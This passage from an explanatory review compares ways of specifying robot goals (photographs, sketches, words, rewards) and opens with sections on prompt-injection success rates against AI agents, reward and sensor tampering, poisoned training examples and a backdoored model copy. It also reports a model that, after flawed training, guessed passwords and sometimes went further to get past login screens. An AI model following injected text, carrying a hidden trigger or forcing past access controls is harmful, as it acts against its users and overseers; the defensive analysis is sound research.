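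The chance of at least one success grows almost as fast as it would if the attempts were independent. At 0.4% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.996¹⁵ = 5.8%, against the 4.8% measured. A low rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring when an attacker can easily make many. At 0.1%, an email sent to a thousand inboxes would still hijack about one agent on average.

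OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI trained the model against an automated attacker, much as Yin and colleagues trained their agents on altered inputs. The test used the same family of attackers, so the result may slightly overstate the model's resistance.

Attackers that adapt to their target are a harder test than any fixed list of attacks. Anthropic had an automated attacker practise on 40 coding scenarios and then make 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1. An extra filter that inspects outside content before the model acts on it reduced this to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Real attackers rarely know the exact situation in advance or get to make 200 attempts unnoticed, so these figures are closer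 to a worst case than to everyday risk.

All the successful attacks in the unfiltered test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a safety filter flags a request as possible hacking, Fable 5.1's product passes it to Opus 4.8, which happened with about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A product that switches between models can therefore be hijacked through the weakest one, even when the newest resists attacks.

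Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that attacks always failed in one restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a similar test in September, Anthropic found that two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two of 14 scenarios. That is a large improvement in seven months. It matters for robots too, because an agent that operates a screen reads much of its text from pictures.

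### Corrupting a reward

After training, a note left on the table can't change a reward such as −d, because the finished policy doesn't compute the reward. But during training the program needs a measurement of the distance d, and an outsider may be able to tamper with the sensor that provides it.

How much tampering it takes depends partly on the formula. Suppose that in a share q of training steps, at random, the sensor measures the distance to a false spot 10 centimetres from the coaster. If the mug is x centimetres from the coaster on the way to that spot, its average reward is

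$$-(1-q)\,x-q\,(10-x)$$

At q = 0.3, a mug on the coaster scores −3 and one on the false spot scores −7, so the robot still learns the right goal. The false spot wins only if the outsider controls more than half the steps. If the designer had used the squared distance instead, the average reward would be

$$-(1-q)\,x^2-q\,(10-x)^2$$

which is highest at x = 10q. At q = 0.3, the robot would learn to leave the mug 3 centimetres off centre. Since the coaster leaves only 1 centimetre of leeway, tampering with just over a tenth of the steps would spoil the task.

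Changing an objective set by success examples can take much less tampering. The prankster from earlier adds photographs of a mug at the table's edge to the 80 real ones. If the robot learns by recursive classification, and its record shows the mug on the coaster 10% of the time and at that spot on the edge 0.5% of the time, five added photographs are enough to make the edge's implied reward higher than the coaster's. Dividing each scene's share of the photographs by its share of the record gives (5/85) / 0.005 = 11.8 for the edge and (80/85) / 0.10 = 9.4 for the coaster. The rarer the false goal is in the record, the fewer photographs it takes. If the robot keeps practising, the edge becomes more common in the record and the edge's implied reward falls, so the prank would partly wear off.

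These calculations assume that all the tampering favours one false goal. Random errors do much less damage, as Gupta and Joshi also found in their survey of automatic checkers. The pattern of the corruption matters more than the amount, as it does with the goal image.

An outsider who could add tasks to a training set might be able to give a model a habit, as Anthropic may have done by accident. In a small share of the tasks used to train Claude Mythos 5.1 to operate computers, the model reached a login screen without having been given a password, and training rewarded it for guessing common ones. In new environments without this fault, the model tried to guess login details every time it reached such a screen. In about 20% of attempts, it did something more extreme to get past the screen. It is unclear whether the faulty tasks caused this behavior, because every other Claude model in the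 test also guessed every time. Anthropic removed about half of its computer-use environments from future training runs until it could fix them.

An outsider could also tamper with the trained model instead of the reward. Bhosikar and colleagues cite a separate study in which someone publishes a poisoned copy of a model like LeWorldModel. The copy contains a hidden trigger that takes over the agent's actions, and the trigger remains after another team trains the model further for its own robot.

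### What protects each specification

The table compares the ways an outsider could change the objective. The entries for goal images, camera images and text are based on experiments, while those for examples and reward functions are based mainly on reasoning like the calculations above.

| What the outsider changes | When | Would a person notice? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | Each use | Not by looking | The chosen false goal, in most episodes |
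| Camera images | Each use | Not by looking | Failure or a chosen false goal |
| Text the agent reads | Each use | Yes, if somebody reads it | A chosen action, such as forwarding messages |
| Success examples | Training | Probably, in a set of 80 | A chosen false goal |
| Reward code | Training | Yes, if somebody reads it | A chosen false goal |
| Sensor behind the reward | Training | Only by checking its readings | A chosen false goal if the error is consistent, slower learning if it is random |

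The instruction "forward these messages" looks wrong to anyone who sees it in an email, whereas people can't see the change in an altered photograph. This advantage of words is smaller in practice, because people use agents to avoid reading everything themselves. Users also won't discover the instruction by checking their own request, which is unchanged.

Software can detect changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to see. It computes a short fingerprint from the image file, which changes if even one pixel does. If the owner stores the fingerprint when taking the photograph, the robot can refuse any goal image that doesn't match. This also works for a set of success examples and for reward code, provided nobody tampered with them before the owner approved them. It doesn't work for camera images, which are always new, or for emails and web pages, which the agent is supposed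 to read even though strangers wrote them.

For text, the more promising defence is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. In a test with 110 browsing environments, Anthropic found that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards. None succeeded once one filter inspected incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. The second filter can help even when the model has been fooled, because it checks the action rather than the words that led to it. A household robot could have similar limits, so that a note might still get it to put the mug in the sink but not to unlock the front door.

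## Which way does better in side-by-side tests, and does combining them help?

In tests that keep the robot and the task the same and change only the specification, robots usually do better with a picture of the goal than with words alone, and better still with both. But many of these tests are small, and in several of them the picture took more work to provide than the words.

### Photographs and words

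In *Octo*, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained a robot policy that accepts either an instruction or a goal image, so they could switch between the two without changing anything else. On a small robot arm, its success rate was 25% higher with goal images than with language. The language result comes from two tasks with ten trials each, so one trial changes that success rate by 5 percentage points.

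The training data also favoured goal images, because hindsight relabelling supplied one for every recording, while only 56% of the data had written instructions. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that goal images give more information about how to do a task, but they also name the missing instructions as a likely cause of the gap. The test can't separate the two explanations. Octo had at most 93 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of current robot models, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

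### Too much detail or too little

Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches*, suggest why pictures and words fail differently. Words under-specify the final state, because many arrangements satisfy "put the mug on the coaster", while a goal image over-specifies it, because the picture also fixes the background. A specification can cover the route as well as the result, and a full video of the task over-specifies the route because it includes every wobble of the arm.

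A line drawing of the finished scene gives more detail than a sentence and less than a photograph. It can show where the mug should go and leave out the lamp. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) compared all three. They adapted RT-1, an existing policy that follows instructions in words, to accept pictures instead. Then they trained one version on photographs and another mostly on sketches, using the same roughly 80,000 recordings. Drawing a sketch for every recording was impractical, so they drew 500, used them to train a network that turns photographs into line drawings, and applied it to the last frame of each recording.

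In ordinary conditions, the three policies did about equally well on most of the six skills, each tested in 15 scenes. The researchers then ran 15 trials with ambiguous or unfamiliar wording, such as "move apple near orange" when there were several oranges, and 15 trials with five to nine extra objects on the table. The error in the table below is the distance in pixels between the objects' final positions and their positions in a reference photograph. The other measure is how often the robot kept redoing the task, sometimes knocking things over.

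| Test | Measure | Words | Sketch | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | Error | 8.0 | 4.5 | Not tested |
| Ambiguous wording | Excessive retrying | 40% | 13% | Not tested |
| Extra objects | Error | Not tested | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Extra objects | Excessive retrying | Not tested | 13% | 67% |

Sundaresan and colleagues describe the sketches as about twice as precise. Errors were 1.8 times as large with words as with sketches, and 1.7 times as large with photographs. The retrying fits over-specification, since a robot that tries to match every detail of a photograph has trouble detecting when it has finished.

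However, the person drawing the sketch usually traced a photograph of the finished scene, which someone had already arranged. When the person drew freehand while looking at the photograph, the error for moving one object near another rose from 3.5 to 7.2 pixels, compared with 5.4 for RT-1 with plain instructions. The freehand test had only five trials, but it suggests that someone who sketches a scene from imagination could lose much of the advantage.

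Measuring position also favours policies that use pictures, even when they fail the task. When the task was to stand a can upright, these policies tended to put it in the right place but leave it on its side. RT-1 did stand cans up, but its position error was larger, at 7.8 pixels compared with 5.1 for sketches and 4.2 for photographs.

Gu and colleagues used a different kind of drawing, in which a person draws the gripper's path on a picture of the current scene and circles the points where it should close and open. They tested this on seven skills that were not in the training data, such as folding a towel and picking something up from a chair, with 64 trials for each policy.

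| What the policy received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Drawn path with heights marked | 67% |
| Drawn path without heights | 50% |
| Goal image | 26% |
| Words (RT-1) | 16.7% |
| Words (RT-2, also trained on internet data) | 11.1% |

This comparison is uneven because whoever draws the path has already worked out part of how to do the task. Still, the policy did more than trace the path. With paths extracted from videos of people picking things up, it succeeded in at least 94% of attempts, while a simple planner that followed the same paths exactly succeeded in 42%.

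A drawn path can also show a route around the vase, which a photograph of the finished scene can't. But the policy follows the path only approximately. Gu and colleagues note that a user might want it to follow the line more closely near fragile objects, but their system gives the user no way to request that.

### What is easier for people?

*ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) lets people edit a picture of the room so they don't have to arrange the scene for a goal photograph. To put a mug on a coaster, the user drags the mug across the picture, and the program adds the new picture to a timeline of steps.

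Ten people used this program and a version in which they typed each step. They did four simulated kitchen tasks with each, including sorting fruit and washing dishes.

| Average for each task | Editing pictures | Typing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 111 seconds | 364 seconds |
| Errors | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Missing steps, included in errors | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Confidence that a robot would understand, out of 7 | 6.4 | 4.7 |

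The difference in total errors was not statistically significant, but people left out significantly fewer steps when they edited pictures. When typing, they had trouble keeping track of where everything was, and one compared it to "playing a game of blindfolded chess".

Mahadevan and colleagues call this the best case for pictures and the worst case for text. Participants had to type a separate instruction for each object they moved, though they might have preferred to give one broader instruction or say it aloud. The tasks also included duplicate objects and exact positions, which are awkward to describe, whereas a sentence may well be quicker when there is only one mug and one coaster.

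No robot carried out the participants' instructions, so the confidence ratings don't show that a robot would have understood them. In a separate test, the researchers gave a language model edited pictures and had it write the robot's program. For a task involving washing an orange, eight of ten programs did what the pictures showed, but six of the ten also moved a second orange that should have stayed put. People may therefore be too confident about pictures, which look unambiguous to the person who made them.

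### Giving the robot both

Two specifications can each supply what the other leaves out. Suppose there are two identical mugs on a table and two coasters, one red and one green. A photograph of the goal shows which mug to move, but the coasters have since changed places, so the robot can't tell whether to use the red coaster or the one on the left. The instruction "put the mug on the red coaster" identifies the coaster but not the mug. A robot that moves perfectly will be right half the time with either specification alone and every time with both.

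Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, tested this idea with a simulated arm and 300 tasks of putting an object in a container. Their best policy received only the first and last frames of each visual demonstration, so the demonstration was closer to a pair of before-and-after photographs. Each instruction referred to the container by either its colour or its position, and the containers could move between the demonstration and the test.

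In the main test, the policy trained on 198 tasks and then attempted 102 others involving new objects, colours and shapes. The instruction fully specified each task but could use unfamiliar words, while the demonstration left the container unclear. An easier test used familiar objects but described them by new colours and shapes. In another test, the scene contained two identical objects, and the policy needed the demonstration to identify which one to move and the instruction to identify the container.

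| Test | Words alone | Demonstration alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, colours and shapes | 17.1% | 20.8% | 25.8% |
| New colours and shapes only | 25.4% | 20.0% | 31.6% |
| Two identical objects | 18.4% | 27.5% | 30.5% |

Each figure in the top row comes from 6,120 trials and each in the middle row from 3,240, so chance in individual trials matters little. But results also varied between training runs, typically by 2 to 6 percentage points, and each policy had only three runs, so the 3-point gain in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. That is disappointing, because in this test each specification supplied exactly what the other lacked.

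The combination fell well short of the ideal case because the robot often failed for other reasons. Even a policy trained directly on the 102 test tasks succeeded only 69.3% of the time. These figures are all somewhat inflated because Yu and Mooney averaged the ten best of the 80 to 90 evaluations they ran during training.

Without an instruction, the policy needed about 50 extra demonstrations of each new task to do as well as the policy that received both a demonstration and an instruction. But the benefit depended on how the network combined the two. When the researchers simply attached both to the policy's encoding of the camera image, success fell to 7.9%, worse than with either one alone.

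### Pictures made from the words

A model can generate the picture from the instruction, so a person doesn't have to provide it. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence that uses such pictures. The robot receives an instruction for its current step, such as "open the fridge door". A second network, the world model, generates pictures of what the robot's cameras should see once that step is done. The policy then receives the pictures along with the instruction. The world model generates new pictures whenever the instruction changes, or after four seconds if it doesn't.

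Only a quarter of π0.7's training examples included such pictures, so it can work with or without them. The same trained policy can therefore be tested on the same tasks both ways, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

The pictures made little difference on short new tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker. They helped with unusual wording, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and with longer kitchen tasks in which a person talked the robot through each step. They also helped a large two-armed robot fold clothes, although all the folding data came from other robots. With the pictures, it folded a shirt in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who controlled the same robot remotely and were folding a shirt with it for the first time, succeeded in 80.6% of 30 attempts.

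The pictures mattered most when the instruction went against the patterns in the training data. That data included moving food from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way round. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the pictures were critical to success.

This fits the earlier finding that robots ignore words when the scene already predicts the movement. A picture of the scene a few seconds from now gives much more information about the next movement than a sentence does, so a policy that ignores the picture in training predicts movements much less accurately. Ai and colleagues found that the model learned significantly faster when it had the pictures, which is partly why they left them out of most examples.

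The person, however, has given the robot no new information. The world model generates the pictures from the same instruction, so any extra information must come from the world model, which was trained on images and videos from the web as well as on robot data. The comparison therefore can't show whether pictures are a better format than words, or whether the policy just benefits from a second large network that interprets the words better. One way to test this would be to have the second network produce a detailed written description instead of pictures.

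### When the picture is wrong

Drawing the goal also adds a new source of error. If the world model misinterprets "mug" and draws a glass on the coaster, a policy that follows pictures closely will deliver the glass. The drawing can also go wrong in ways a sentence can't, such as by leaving out the vase, which gives the robot a reason to clear it away.

Good-looking pictures are not necessarily good goals for a robot. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) compared several image editors by using them to draw goals for fixed robot policies. In CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot does up to five tasks in a row, Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT Image 1.5 led to worse results than much smaller editors that the researchers had trained for the purpose. With one of the two policies tested, the robot completed all five tasks 30.9% of the time with goals from the best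 small editor and 4.4% of the time with goals from Gemini. If every task were equally hard, these rates would correspond to success on about 79% of individual tasks with the small editor and 54% with Gemini, since 0.79⁵ ≈ 0.31 and 0.54⁵ ≈ 0.05.

The small editors first mark where the object is, then where it should end up, and then draw the finished scene. Training penalizes them for changing anything outside the marked areas. They had also trained on about 22,000 examples from CALVIN, which the general-purpose editors presumably had not, so some of the small editors' advantage may come from familiarity with the simulator.

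The ranking was different on SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator built to predict how policies will do on real robots. Gemini's goals gave the best results there, and the small editors came second. The test had four tasks with 24 attempts each.

In both simulators, the robot's success depended strongly on whether the picture showed the right object in the right final state, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 across editors. Its correlation with how realistic the picture looked was about zero. These correlations are rough because there were few editors, but they make sense, since a slightly blurred picture of a mug on the coaster is a better goal than a realistic picture of the mug beside it.

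Despite these errors, Chatterjee and colleagues found that adding a visual goal worked better than text alone for every number of tasks from one to five.

A person can check a drawn goal before the robot moves. If a VLA misinterprets an instruction, nobody finds out until the arm moves the wrong way. Some evidence suggests that a program could also reject some bad goals. Chatterjee and colleagues built an automatic system for grading edited pictures, and its judgements agreed with people's 91.7% of the time on 278 examples, compared with 71.2% for an existing benchmark.

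But grading pictures as a job is different from glancing at one before telling a robot to go ahead. ImageInThat can draw steps from typed instructions, which would have been a natural way to test this, but Mahadevan and colleagues left that feature out of their timed comparison. Checking also has to keep up with the robot. If π0.7 replaces its pictures every four seconds, a five-minute task involves at least 75 sets of them. Showing the owner one picture of the finished scene at the start would be more practical, but the owner still couldn't spot deliberate alterations that are invisible to the eye.

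### Where is the hand-written reward?

None of these comparisons tests a hand-written reward against a picture or a sentence on the same task. In the closest test, π0.7 performed about as well as specialist models that had each practised one job, such as making espresso, by reinforcement learning. But π0.7 had trained on recordings of those specialists, so some of its skill may come from their rewards. The cloth-draping experiment described earlier compared a simple reward with success photographs, but the robot trained on that reward had no camera input.

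Part of the difficulty is that a person can give a picture or a sentence to a finished policy, whereas a reward has to shape the policy during training. Sundaresan and colleagues trained their robot by imitation partly because it is hard to write a reward that measures how well a scene matches a sketch. The methods also require work at different times, so which one takes less work depends on how often the person wants the task done. Suppose it takes ten hours to write a reward for the mug task and train a robot on it, while arranging and photographing the finished scene takes two minutes per delivery. Photographs take less total time for fewer than 300 deliveries, and the reward takes less for more than 300.

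The result would also depend on who wrote the reward, since language models wrote better rewards than human experts did for the simulated tabletop tasks described earlier. In a simulator, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded can also serve as a reward. If the reward's author is allowed to use that program, the reward matches the test by construction. Otherwise, the experiment mostly measures how well the author can guess what the program contains.

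A fairer test would give different people the same amount of time to get a robot to put a mug on a coaster, using photographs, words or code. Judges who didn't know which method each person had used would then assess the finished scenes. The robot's practice time would have to count too. At 90 minutes per policy, as in the original mug experiment, 30 people writing rewards would need 45 hours of robot time before the first trial.
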